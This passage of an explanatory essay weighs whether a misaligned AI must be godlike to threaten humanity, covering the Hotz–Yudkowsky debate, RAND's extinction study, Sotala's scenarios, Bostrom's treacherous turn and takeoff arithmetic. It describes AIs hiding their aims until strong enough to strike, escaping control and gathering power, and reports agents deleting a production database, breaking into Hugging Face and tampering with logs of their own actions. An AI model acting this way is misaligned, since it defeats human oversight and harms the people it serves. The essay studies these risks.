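# Must a misaligned AI become godlike to threaten humanity? The case for and against a slow, resource-limited takeover

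## The question and the terms it turns on

People who study the dangers of artificial intelligence disagree about how powerful an AI would have to be to threaten humanity. Some hold that a program in a data centre is harmless until it can reshape the physical world, and that people would cut its electricity long before then. Others reply that a catastrophe doesn't require a godlike AI, because large numbers of ordinary AIs, or rival AIs slowly gathering money, computers and machines, could also cause one. The programmer George Hotz and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky publicly debated much of this in 2023. The dispute is hard to follow partly because people on both sides use the same few words for different things.

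A *misaligned* AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review that more than 100 experts helped prepare, describes two ways this can happen. First, developers may train a system on an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback from human evaluators made AI systems better at convincing the evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at giving correct answers. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers taught an AI to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the AI ignored it and went to the old spot.

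An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser, a code editor or a bank account. Agents matter here because their mistakes are actions. In July 2025 a coding agent from Replit deleted a company's production database, the live records the business ran on, during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. *The Missing Boundary* (2026), which cites that incident, reports experiments on how agents with legitimate, solvable tasks come to do such things. Substantial violations appeared when an agent's restrictions had come to influence it less over a long task and a harmful action was within its reach; neither condition was enough alone. It is debatable whether Replit's agent had an unintended goal or just blundered, but either way an agent far from superhuman acted against its users' wishes.

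A *superintelligence* is an AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. A chess program that beats the world champion does not qualify, because it can do nothing else. People use "godlike AI" loosely for the extreme form, which they imagine inventing working nanotechnology on its own. *Takeoff* is the transition from roughly human-level AI to something far more capable. A fast takeoff takes days to months. For example, an AI might do a good programmer's work in March and surpass every research institute in the world by May. A slow takeoff takes years to decades.

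### Capability, speed and number

When people ask whether a misaligned AI must be "godlike" to threaten humanity, they are asking three things at once: how capable the AI is, how fast it gains power, and whether there is one AI or many. These are easy to confuse because the image of a single machine that is brilliant from the start and conquers the world within a week combines the extremes of all three.

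A takeover can be slow even if the AI behind it is godlike. For example, AI systems could improve steadily for thirty years, with no sudden jump, while companies and governments give them more and more of the work of running things. By the end, the best of them could outplan any human institution, and they would hold most of the positions from which anyone might have stopped them. A takeover could also be slow after a fast takeoff, if a superintelligence appeared overnight and then spent twenty years making itself useful and gathering influence.

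*Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"* (Sotala, 2018) describes the opposite case, in which AIs act fast but are not godlike. Many groups build misaligned AIs that are not yet enormously capable. Each AI reasons that a stronger rival may soon appear, so its own chances, already poor, will only get worse. Several of them strike early and do catastrophic damage before people contain them. To do this they need a few "crucial capabilities", such as social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare, but they can be mediocre at everything else. How good an AI must be at any of these depends on how well the world is defended, so there may be no fixed level of capability at which AI becomes dangerous.

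The number of AIs matters as well as their intelligence. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk, the danger of extinction or permanent ruin), argues that one mind, however clever, has very little power. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while an average person today can order drinks from overseas because of the accumulated work of a whole society. The Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the mathematician John von Neumann working on it. Grace concludes that an AI somewhat smarter than any human should contribute a lot to a particular research project, but should not be expected to outdo humanity in general.

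That is a good reason to doubt that a single, slightly superhuman AI could take over quickly. As Grace acknowledges, it is no reassurance about a million AIs working together, which would be more like a society than a lone genius. More AIs don't always mean more danger, because AIs that compete may get in one another's way or warn people about one another. But competition can also push them to act sooner, as in Sotala's scenario, so that trouble starts at a lower level of capability.

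### Four outcomes

"Threaten humanity" is at least as vague as "godlike". It can mean a disaster that kills millions, a loss of human control, a takeover that leaves people alive, or extinction. These outcomes require different amounts of power, and each doesn't necessarily include the one listed before it, since a takeover might kill nobody.

A disaster with millions of deaths is the outcome that requires the least intelligence from an AI. Sotala points out that whoever has authority over a nuclear power's arsenal could start a third world war with ordinary human intelligence. An AI in that position would need no more intelligence than that, and it would not have to survive the war or gain anything from it.

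Loss of control is harder to define. Bengio and colleagues use the term for cases where AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. They distinguish an active form, in which AI systems undermine human oversight, from a passive one, in which people come to rely on AI so heavily for important decisions that their own control weakens. A *rogue AI* is one that operates outside the control of the people responsible for it. It belongs to the active form, and the passive form can occur without one.

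In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) define control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On this view, losing control of an AI system is different from losing control of our own future, which can happen through disruption alone, without any AI gaining control, and with AI far below superintelligence. The definition is broad enough that, as Chin and colleagues say, the potential for such losses has existed for a long time, and many of them would be bearable. The loss that matters for the fate of humanity is *disempowerment*, in which people lose the ability to steer their own future, whether by force or through a gradual loss of influence.

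In a *takeover*, AIs gain lasting control over the world's main resources and decisions, against people's will. People may survive, perhaps even comfortably, but they no longer decide what happens. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) makes the related point that if nobody can regain control, the result need not be extinction and could be anything from a dystopia to the complete marginalisation of humanity, locked in indefinitely.

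Extinction is much harder to cause than mass death. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the American policy research organisation RAND, described how a small team there looked for ways an AI could kill everyone. Launching all of the more than 12,000 nuclear warheads in existence would most likely not be enough. A disease that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave more than 800,000 people, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The team did find two possible routes. An AI could release several engineered diseases and find some way to reach the communities that isolated themselves, or it could secretly manufacture a few hundred megatons of greenhouse gases far more potent than carbon dioxide. Either route would require the AI to aim at extinction, control key physical systems, persuade people to help while hiding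 what it was doing, and keep operating without human support once society collapsed. The last requirement is close to what the researcher Ajeya Cotra calls *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AIs and machines that could maintain and copy themselves indefinitely if every human died.

The Existential Risk Observatory, replying to RAND, objected that an AI that had taken control would not need to hurry. It would probably keep that control, and could have billions of years to carry out its plan. This seems right, and it means that the difficulties Vermeer describes matter most for an AI that must kill people while they can still fight back. After a lasting takeover, extinction would depend less on the AI's power than on its goals. But the objection does not show how a disaster without a takeover would lead to extinction, because survivors who still run their own affairs can rebuild and defend themselves.

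Much of the disagreement over godlike AI arises because people have different outcomes in mind. One person can say that an AI in a data centre could never kill every human being, and another that it could cause ten million deaths, without contradicting each other. The same problem affects "p(doom)", a personal estimate of the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several of these estimates. The AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy has said 99.99%, Elon Musk about 20%, and Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei 10% to 25%, while the AI scientist Yann LeCun thinks doom much less likely than a nuclear holocaust. Axios notes that some people mean extinction by "doom" and others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society, so readers cannot tell from the figures alone how much of the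 spread reflects disagreement about AI.

### Decisive and major strategic advantage

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a *decisive strategic advantage* as a lead, in technology and in other respects, large enough to let an AI achieve "complete world domination". The lead required depends on the state of the world. The Effective Altruism Forum's encyclopedia entry on the term says that a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. By the same reasoning, an AI that could have overpowered the world of 2020 might be unable to overpower a world full of other strong AIs. The entry also says that domination may be much harder than destruction, since the winner might have to be safe from every present and future attack.

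In *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk*, the book chapter that the earlier post summarises, Sotala (2019) argues that it may be unwise to look only at domination. An AI could wreck civilisation and destroy itself in the process without ever dominating anything. Sotala therefore defines a *major strategic advantage* as one "sufficient to pose a catastrophic risk to human society". Catastrophic here means serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

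Each of the four example scenarios in Sotala's post combines a level of advantage with a level of capability and a number of AIs. The third column gives the capability an AI reaches before it stops cooperating with people.

| Scenario | Strategic advantage | Capability before it stops cooperating | Number of AIs |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI improves itself, escapes and secretly gathers resources before it strikes | Decisive | High | One |
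| Companies and governments hand over functions to AIs until they depend on them | Major | High | Many |
| Weak AIs strike early for fear of stronger rivals | Major | Low | Many |
| A company follows its strategy AI's advice until the company dominates the world | Decisive | High | One |

The AI in the last row has power without ever escaping confinement, because people do what it recommends.

In these terms, a disaster that kills millions requires at most a major strategic advantage, while a takeover requires a decisive one, held by a single AI or by several together. Neither term fits passive loss of control well, because people can drift into it before any AI has an advantage to use. Sotala suggests that a catastrophe caused with only a major advantage could also weaken institutions and hinder cooperation so much that the next AI project to go out of control does even more damage.

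This report is about what misaligned AIs could do. Whether AIs will be misaligned is a separate question, and the report assumes that some are. Bengio and colleagues say that a loss of control would require three things: AIs with the ability to undermine human control, a propensity to use that ability harmfully, and a setting that gives them the access and opportunity to do so. The argument over godlike power is about ability and setting. Vermeer's team likewise examined only whether an AI could wipe people out, not whether it would try.

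Misalignment alone does not make an AI a threat, however. The AI that went to the coin's old spot was misaligned but endangered nobody. Grace gives the example of a chess player in the middle of a game. If the player cares most about winning that game, it makes no sense to leave and raise money for better training. An AI with equally short-term goals would have as little reason to take over the world. The assumption therefore has to be somewhat stronger: at least some misaligned AIs have goals that power over people would help them achieve, and those goals are long-term enough to make that power worth acquiring.

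## The case that an AI without physical power can be stopped

An AI with such goals would still have to get the power it wanted, and many sceptics think it would fail at this step. They usually make the point in a sentence or two, so it helps to set their reasoning out in full:

1. An AI running on servers can affect the world only through machines, money and people.
2. To gain lasting power it must build things, and building is slow and visible.
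3. While it builds, people control its electricity, its chips and its supplies.
4. People would notice what it was doing and would stop it.
5. Only an AI that could skip the building stage would escape this, and only a godlike AI could skip it.

Therefore only a godlike AI is dangerous.

Suppose a misaligned AI in a data centre wants its own chip factory, so that nobody can ration its computing power. It can't build the factory itself, so it has to get money, lease land, hire contractors, order machines that only a few companies make, and arrange for a great deal of electricity. At each step it deals with people who send invoices, inspect sites and ask who the customer is. The factory takes years to build, and for all of that time the AI runs on somebody else's computers, in a building that people can find. The AI's operator, the data centre's owner, the electricity supplier or the bank could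 end the project.

The argument applies even to a brilliant AI. Such an AI would plan the factory better and might hide its purpose behind shell companies, but it couldn't make the concrete set any faster. To do without factories and contractors, it would need something like microscopic machines that copy themselves out of ordinary materials, and it would have to design them correctly on the first attempt. This is why the fifth premise calls for a godlike AI.

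The conclusion is too broad. The second premise is about lasting power, but an AI doesn't need it to kill ten million people. The weak AIs in Sotala's scenario strike early to preempt stronger rivals, and they build nothing that lasts. So the argument can show at most that only a godlike AI could take over.

The sceptics' argument also fails if any of its premises is false, just as they often say a takeover would fail if any one of many steps went wrong. Someone who is 90% confident of each of the first four premises, and treats them as independent, should be only about 66% confident that all four are true. The other 34% isn't the probability of catastrophe, because an AI might escape people's notice and then fail for another reason.

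### Turing and the power switch

The idea of stopping a thinking machine by cutting its power is almost as old as the electronic computer. *Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) quotes the mathematician Alan Turing's talk "Can Digital Computers Think?", which the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951. Turing said that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do, and asked where we should be then. Even if we could keep the machines "in a subservient position", he said, for instance by "turning off the power at strategic moments", we should still feel humbled as a species.

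Turing assumed for the sake of discussion that the switch would work, but he never claimed it would, so he wasn't making the sceptic's argument. He then turned to human pride, comparing the danger to the possibility that the pig or the rat might supersede us. He thought that if the danger came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

Turing sounded less reassuring in another talk from about the same time, "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory". He said that machines would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He thought that machine thinking, once started, would probably soon outstrip us, and that at some stage we should "expect the machines to take control". He cited Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872), in which a country's people have destroyed their machines for fear of being ruled by them.

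It is unclear how literally to take these remarks. Gonçalves reads the talks as satire with a serious point, aimed at intellectuals who feared for their own standing, and thinks Turing hoped that intelligent machines would spread power more widely. On that reading, neither talk offers an engineer's judgement about whether a machine could be switched off. Still, turning off the power "at strategic moments" requires somebody to know which moments those are, which is a real difficulty for the sceptic.

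### Hotz and Yudkowsky

George Hotz and Eliezer Yudkowsky spent much of their August 2023 debate on that difficulty. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel moderated the ninety-minute conversation on YouTube. Miessler (2023), in *Thoughts on the Eliezer vs. Hotz AI Safety Debate*, found it fun but frustrating, because the two men moved on from each disagreement before pinning it down and resolving it. Their points are easier to follow when matched to the premises than in the order they made them.

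Hotz conceded at the start that an AI could improve itself and that a very intelligent AI could have almost any goal. He denied that an AI could improve itself on a server farm, with no other resources, until it could kill everyone with tiny diamond machines it had invented. He considered that an extraordinary claim and asked for extraordinary evidence.

He gave a reason the next day in a blog post, *Yesterday I debated Eliezer Yudkowsky* (geohot, 2023): "Search and optimization are not magic, they are just hard." He assumes everyone agrees that a superintelligence couldn't crack the keys of AES, a standard encryption method. He thinks many other searches will stay hard for it too, including the search for a nanobot design that works the first time. He also expects AIs that program better than he does to keep writing bugs, because avoiding them all would make an AI too slow to compete. If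 he is right, an AI would have to test its inventions in the physical world, where people would see what it was building.

The comparison with encryption is weaker than it looks, because cryptographers designed AES to have no shortcut to the key, and nobody designed chemistry that way. In the debate, Hotz pointed out that AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, had learned from data rather than reasoned from physics. Yudkowsky pointed out that the data already existed, so AlphaFold had needed no new experiments. Existing data can therefore replace some laboratory work, but we can't tell from AlphaFold whether it could replace all of the work needed to design a machine that nobody has built. When Hotz called self-replication a pipe dream, Yudkowsky mentioned bacteria, which show that self-replicating machines are possible but not how hard they are to design.

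Yudkowsky expects a superintelligence to use nanotechnology, but he told Hotz that his case didn't depend on it. He said an AI could defeat humanity without being godlike or suddenly becoming more capable, as long as it was far enough ahead of us. As an example, they discussed a 1999 chess game in which the world champion Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. Hotz thought that with more practice the crowd would have beaten him easily. Yudkowsky answered that no group of people, however long they practised, could beat the chess program Stockfish. Stockfish can only play chess and doesn't play perfectly, but it is far enough ahead of humans to win.

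This is a good reply to the claim that only a godlike AI could outplay humanity, but a weaker reply to the five premises, because in chess both sides begin with the same pieces. No program, however strong, can win with a lone king. The sceptic thinks that an AI on a server farm starts in roughly that position and has to collect its other pieces while its opponents watch. It would therefore help to know how much extra skill makes up for a given disadvantage in material. Yudkowsky asked Hotz early on what gap in capability and speed he thought would be enough to doom us, but Hotz wanted to talk about timing, and they did not arrive at even a rough figure.

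Hotz cared about timing because it tells people when to shut an AI down. He added that politicians would rightly want to know whether superintelligence was one, ten or a thousand years away before acting. Yudkowsky replied that it is much harder to predict when these things will happen than how they will end. *Some thoughts on George Hotz vs Eliezer Yudkowsky*, a viewer's commentary, agrees with Hotz that timing is important but argues that he had no answer to this reply. It says he argued from ignorance by concluding that superintelligence must be decades off because nobody knows the date.

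That criticism seems fair, but it doesn't weaken the sceptic's case much. People can put out a fire they didn't forecast if an alarm gives them enough time before it grows too big. Similarly, a sceptic can rely on warning signs instead of predicted dates, provided that AIs become dangerous gradually and the signs are hard to misread.

This also explains why the two men disagreed about how much a sudden jump in AI ability mattered. Hotz had come to argue that no such jump would happen within ten years, and he kept returning to the point. Yudkowsky kept answering that he disagreed, but that his case didn't depend on it. Hotz's argument would fail if AIs improved overnight, because the alarm would be useless. If they improve slowly, Yudkowsky can still say that people will waste the time. When Hotz suggested that extra years would let researchers solve alignment, the problem of giving AIs the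 goals we intend, Yudkowsky laughed. He said he had seen the people working on it and they were not going to solve it.

Hotz also expected AIs to fight one another, because he doubted they could trust each other enough to cooperate, and he counted on having some AIs on his side. Yudkowsky thought that sufficiently capable AIs would find a way to cooperate with each other and exclude people. He said that some AIs might help us, but others would be so much more powerful that no number of humans and helpful AIs could match them.

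The sceptic's case is weakest on what happens after the slow part. Hotz supposed that AIs looking for matter and energy would go to Jupiter before they troubled humans, who fight back. Patel asked why they wouldn't come for humans later. Hotz said that it would all be slow, and a problem for future generations. Yudkowsky objected that exponential growth doesn't work like that, and he is right about the arithmetic. Anything that doubles at a steady rate grows most at the end. Once it reaches 1% of its final size, it has fewer than seven doublings left. A build-up could therefore be slow for decades and still leave people little time once it was large enough to frighten them. A takeover would also still count as one if it came too late to harm anyone now alive.

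### RAND's extinction study

Vermeer and his colleagues at RAND tested a narrower version of the sceptic's view in their May 2025 report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. They started from the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because humans are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for any tool an AI might use to wipe them out. They then looked for a counterexample. Vermeer explained in Scientific American that finding one would mean AI might pose a real risk of extinction.

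The RAND researchers found no plausible route to extinction through nuclear war. That left engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate, and they were unsure about both, according to extracts in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025). They could not determine whether extinction from disease was likely, and they could not rule it out. Climate was the hardest case. They called the large-scale manufacture of powerful greenhouse gases "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although they could not see what an AI would contribute to it.

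The study gave the hypothesis less support than its sceptical reputation suggests. The team also considered that an attacker might combine several methods, and that the survivors of one catastrophe would be more vulnerable to the next. Vermeer's summary was that extinction by AI would be very hard to bring about and would not happen by accident, but that it is not absurd to worry about it.

The RAND team concluded that an AI's attempt at extinction would fail if it lacked any one of the four requirements: the aim itself, control of key physical systems, skill at deceiving people, and independence from human upkeep. The last three are much the same obstacles as in the five premises. The team's point about upkeep considerably helps the sceptic's case. If an AI killed enough people, the infrastructure it currently runs on would almost certainly shut down, because nobody would be left to look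 after the power stations and data centres. An AI that wants to go on existing therefore has a strong reason to wait until machines can do that work. An AI that doesn't care whether it survives has no such reason, but the team thinks it would stop working before it had killed the remaining people.

But the study doesn't support the conclusion that only a godlike AI could overcome these obstacles. None of the four requirements is nanotechnology or any other godlike ability. Vermeer thinks somebody could plausibly create an AI that meets all four, perhaps without intending to. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has a similar list, according to Axios. It concludes that the AI systems of the time could not cause a loss of control, and that to do so AI would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding what it does, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems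 and resisting attempts to shut it down. An AI could improve at each of these a little at a time. Axios adds that some AI agents have recently acted autonomously and maliciously.

Vermeer's advice still follows the sceptic's logic. He opposes shutting down AI development, because people care about its benefits and the catastrophe is highly uncertain. He would prefer fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the gases that heat the planet most, and better pandemic surveillance, along with research on AI safety. The first three would make mass killing harder for any attacker, human or machine, however clever.

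A more recent Lancet study, reported in Common Dreams' *'Malicious Use' of AI, Nuclear War Pose Extinction Threat to Humanity* (2026), treats malicious use of AI and nuclear war as threats of extinction within this century, though it rates the likelihood of each as low. Its view of nuclear war conflicts with RAND's. Malicious use differs from misalignment because it involves people who want the harm done, but it matters to the argument about physical power. Willing human partners can do physical work for an AI, give it access to bank accounts and keep its electricity on from the start.

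The Existential Risk Observatory's main objection to RAND was that extinction is the wrong test, because people who seize power rarely kill everyone they mean to rule. It cited the German bombing of Rotterdam in May 1940, which killed about 1,150 people, after which a country of nine million surrendered. A conqueror only needs to show enough strength to make further resistance look pointless. The Observatory also objected that RAND's team gave no reason why a mind much cleverer than theirs would limit itself to the three methods they had thought of. An AI also wouldn't have to wait for capable robots, since it could steal money and hire people.

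RAND's team can fairly reply that they studied extinction and said so. But the Observatory is right that their result is little reassurance about a takeover, which most people on the other side of the argument fear first.

Rotterdam doesn't show that a takeover would be easy. The Dutch surrendered to an army that was already inside the country and had more bombers ready, and Germany had spent years building that army. The example therefore supports the sceptic's view that power of this kind takes a long time to build and is hard to hide. It gives much less support to the idea that people who notice a threat will stop it, because Germany announced its rearmament in 1935 and other governments didn't act in time.

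### Power that people hand over

The largest gap in the sceptic's argument is in the second premise, which assumes that an AI gets power by making things, as Germany had to build its army. An AI might not have to build anything, because people can also give it power that already exists.

RAND's own study, for example, discusses several ways AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons, including a government deliberately putting AI into the chain of decision. In that case, nobody builds a factory and the AI doesn't have to break in. The same is true in Sotala's example of a company that follows its strategy AI's advice until the company dominates the world. In the chess comparison, the AI starts with only a king, and its opponents give it their own pieces because it plays them so well.

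Once this happens, the other premises become much weaker. People can see the handover, but they don't take it as a warning because it is what they paid for. They still control the electricity, but cutting it would also shut down the system that runs the payments or schedules the hospital's operations, and the disruption would be worse every year. Hotz came close to this worry when he told Yudkowsky that the doom he really feared was AIs giving us everything we ever wanted. That could happen even if every AI stayed on its server farm and humans still controlled every power station.

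The sceptic can answer that people can take back the responsibilities they give an AI, much as companies dismiss managers and governments recall generals. They can hand over those responsibilities in small pieces, with conditions, to systems they know how to replace. A misaligned AI would also have to behave well for years before anyone trusted it with much, and it would do useful work in the meantime.

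This is a reasonable answer, but it gives up what made the original argument attractive, which was that the need for concrete and electricity constrains an AI whatever people think of it. The revised argument relies on people being willing to stop trusting a system that has so far served them well, and being able to manage without it. It also removes the reason to think that only a godlike AI could avoid the building stage. An AI can avoid that stage by doing its job so well that people prefer its decisions to their own, and it could do this while still far from godlike.

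## The case that a far more capable AI would win before anyone reacted

The classic account of an AI takeover, in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, centers on the possibility that an AI might serve people well for years while waiting for a chance to act against them. The AI ends up far more capable than humanity, but it first has to be patient while people can still stop it.

*Superintelligence 8*, an online reading group's summary of a chapter of Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, lists six "superpowers" that would help an AI take over: improving its own intelligence, planning, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and making money. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if the AI is substantially better at it than the rest of civilisation combined. The AI wouldn't need all six at the start, since it could give itself the others if it were good enough at AI research.

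In Bostrom's scenario, researchers build an AI that gradually becomes more useful for improving itself. Once it does most of this work, each improvement speeds up the next, causing an *intelligence explosion*. The AI then prepares in secret by making a long-term plan, pretending to be friendly, and escaping human control if it needs to. It acts openly only later, perhaps starting by killing people so that they can't resist.

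The computer scientist Ernest Davis doubted that so much intelligence would bring so much power. Bostrom had pointed out that a fairly small increase in brain size and complexity gave humans a huge gain in physical power. Davis replied that a much larger increase earlier in our ancestry had no such effect. He suggested that a superintelligence might be to us as an elephant is to a mouse. This is a good reason not to assume that a very intelligent AI would have Bostrom's superpowers. But it gives no reason to doubt the power of an AI that does have them, because Bostrom defines them by what the AI can do.

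### Why the AI would wait

In the book excerpt *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*, Bostrom imagines a period in which driverless trucks crash and military drones fire on civilians. Investigators blame the machines' poor judgement, and engineers respond by making them smarter. People conclude, from good data, that smarter AIs are safer. Researchers then test a self-improving AI in an isolated environment, where it behaves better as its intelligence grows, so they let it out. The AI, which cooperated while it was weak, strikes without warning once it is strong enough, a change Bostrom calls the *treacherous turn*.

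If an AI rebels when it has a 1% chance of success, its developers will probably shut it down or retrain it, but if it cooperates, it may get a better chance later. So it should wait as long as its chances are improving and nobody is likely to replace it first.

But AI companies replace their models every few months, and in Sotala's scenario weak AIs strike early because they fear stronger successors. Bostrom answers that an AI may not mind being replaced if it expects its developers to give the next system similar goals. It might even malfunction on purpose in a reassuring way, so that the engineers who study the failure trust their next design more. This is possible, but the AI would have to be confident about the goals of a system that doesn't exist yet. If its own goals arose by accident, it has reason to doubt that the same accident will recur.

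The AI also doesn't have to be hostile from the beginning. Bostrom gives the example of an AI whose goal is to make its sponsor happy. At first it gives helpful answers and earns money, because it has no better method. Later it becomes clever enough to see that electrodes in the sponsor's brain would work better, and it hides the idea until nobody can stop it. Testing the early system for hidden intentions would find nothing, because it wouldn't have any yet.

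Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, his colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, make a similar argument in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Can we just pull the plug?*, on the book's website, they say a smarter-than-human AI would have a strong incentive to hide its plans until it was too late for people to respond. By the time its operators noticed it had escaped, it could be running on stolen computers or in a rogue state's data centre. It would also understand its own weaknesses, including its obvious need for electricity, better than people do.

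Some current AI systems hide what they do, but they don't wait for a safe time to act, as Bostrom's strategy requires. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe an incident in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 AI agents cybersecurity tests to complete in isolation from one another. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, got onto the internet without permission, broke into the AI company Hugging Face and tried to tamper with the records of their own actions. An AI following Bostrom's strategy would have completed the tests as instructed. Incidents like this reveal only the AIs that don't wait, so we can't use them to determine whether others are waiting.

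Yudkowsky and Soares expect a misaligned AI to become enormously powerful, but their argument doesn't require it. Their book tells the story of Sable, a fictional AI built by a company named Galvanic. In *Why did you have Sable's expansion phase go that way?*, they explain that they chose an especially slow and comprehensible scenario from among the plausible ones. They could have had Galvanic tell Sable to improve itself, and they think it entirely plausible that this would have led easily to superintelligence. Yudkowsky had also told Hotz that an AI only had to be far enough ahead of us. The argument requires an AI that can defeat whoever would oppose it, hide its aims until then, and judge its own strength well enough not to strike too early.

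### What a lead is worth

Bostrom thought a single project would probably pull far ahead of all others, because he expected takeoff to last anywhere from minutes to a few years. If progress is slower, rivals should be close behind. Kokotajlo's *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (2019) argued that one project could win even then. By a soft takeoff he meant something like the Industrial Revolution, but 10 to 100 times faster. He thought a 30-year technological lead had been enough for a decisive advantage during and after the Industrial Revolution. At 10 to 100 times the speed, the same advantage would require a lead of only 0.3 to 3 years, and leads of that size are reasonably common.

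The arithmetic behind this is easy to see if we suppose that capability doubles every *d* months. A project with a lead of *L* months is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as its rival. A six-month lead is worth little when progress is slow and a great deal when it is fast:

| Doubling time (*d*) | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.4 times |
| 4.5 months | 2.5 times |
| 3 months | 4 times |
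| 1 month | 64 times |
| 2 weeks | about 8,000 times |

But the table assumes that the lead stays at six months while progress speeds up. Kokotajlo later wrote in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA* (DSA means decisive strategic advantage) that his original argument was wrong because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. Suppose one project is 60 ideas ahead and its rival gains 10 ideas a month, which puts the rival six months behind. If everyone's progress then speeds up tenfold, the rival can cover those 60 ideas in 18 days. *L* has shrunk as much as *d*, so the leader is no further ahead than before.

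How much the lead shrinks depends on who produces the progress. If every project kept all its discoveries secret, a six-month lead would stay at six months, and the table would apply. If the leader made only 10% of its discoveries itself and got the rest from public work, that lead would shrink dramatically. Kokotajlo still thought a company doing 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years would probably get a decisive advantage. AI companies can keep a good deal to themselves because they use their best models internally first. But Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were only about four months behind the best closed ones.

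An AI can also be far ahead of humanity without being far ahead of other projects' AIs. If every project's AI is misaligned, a close race between the projects helps people only if the AIs get in one another's way.

### Thorstad's objections

The table matters only if *d* gets very short. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, thinks this is unlikely. The singularity hypothesis is that self-improving AIs will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. In Bostrom's version, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months. Thorstad considers this an extraordinary claim and, like Hotz, wants extraordinary evidence for it.

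In Bostrom's model, the rate at which an AI improves is the effort put into improving it divided by the difficulty of improving it. To get explosive growth, he assumed that the difficulty falls as the AI gets smarter, and he supported this with Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Those doublings would show falling difficulty if roughly constant effort had produced them. But Thorstad points out that the effort needed for each doubling rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and he is right that this suggests the difficulty rose.

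The same thing happened in other fields. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs. By the 2000s, it produced fewer than one. Computing power also doesn't translate directly into intelligence. Circuits have about 33 million times as many transistors as they did fifty years ago, but few people would say computers are 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in performance. So an AI that is 64 times as efficient as its rival in the table isn't necessarily 64 times as good at war or persuasion.

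AI research differs from drug research, however, because better AIs can add to the supply of researchers. Progress can therefore speed up even as ideas get harder to find, provided that research labour grows fast enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the evidence and found explosive growth in software plausible, but not established.

In *Rebooting the singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson also reply that a weaker version of the hypothesis is easier to defend and nearly as worrying. One commenter objected to their assumption that twice the computing power gives twice the AI researchers, because copies of one researcher would share blind spots. Kirk-Giannini answered that a company that keeps hiring has to settle for worse people, while copies of an excellent researcher stay excellent. Both effects are probably real,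 and it is hard to say which is larger.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

The best current figures put the doubling time, *d*, at a few months. Chan and colleagues, who include OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic, use an estimate that better software alone halves the computing power needed to train an equally capable AI about every 4.5 months. The length of the tasks that AIs can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. At these rates, a six-month lead means about 2.5 times the training efficiency or 4 times the task length, which is a big commercial advantage but hardly enough to take over the world.

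AIs already do much of the work at the companies that build them. According to Chan and colleagues, the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AIs did with only broad human supervision rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. This doesn't mean that progress is 26% faster. As Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* acknowledges, public benchmarks can't show how much AI speeds up AI development either, so the best evidence comes from inside the companies.

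That evidence suggests a modest effect so far. A July note from METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, quotes Anthropic's estimate that its Mythos model sped up overall research and development by "well short of" a factor of two. Researchers may write far more code without learning much more, because some of the code has little value and experiments also need computing power. The note guesses that overall progress will double in speed when AI makes researchers about 3.5 times as productive, which could happen within about a year. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* guesses that this doubling requires about five times the productivity, and rejects an Anthropic estimate that implies about forty. If software progress doubled in speed, *d* would fall from 4.5 months to a little over two, and a six-month lead would be worth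 a factor of about six.

Progress may already have sped up by more than this. *Over eight months of progress in two* discusses Anthropic's estimate that growth on an index of AI capabilities became 1.86 to 4.28 times faster with Mythos Preview. At the top of that range, the two months after the release of Claude Opus 4.6 brought as much progress as about 8.6 months at the old rate. But a single model doesn't establish a trend, and the speedup may not have come from AIs doing research.

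Full automation could make *d* far shorter. Chan and colleagues model the growth rate of software quality *A* as

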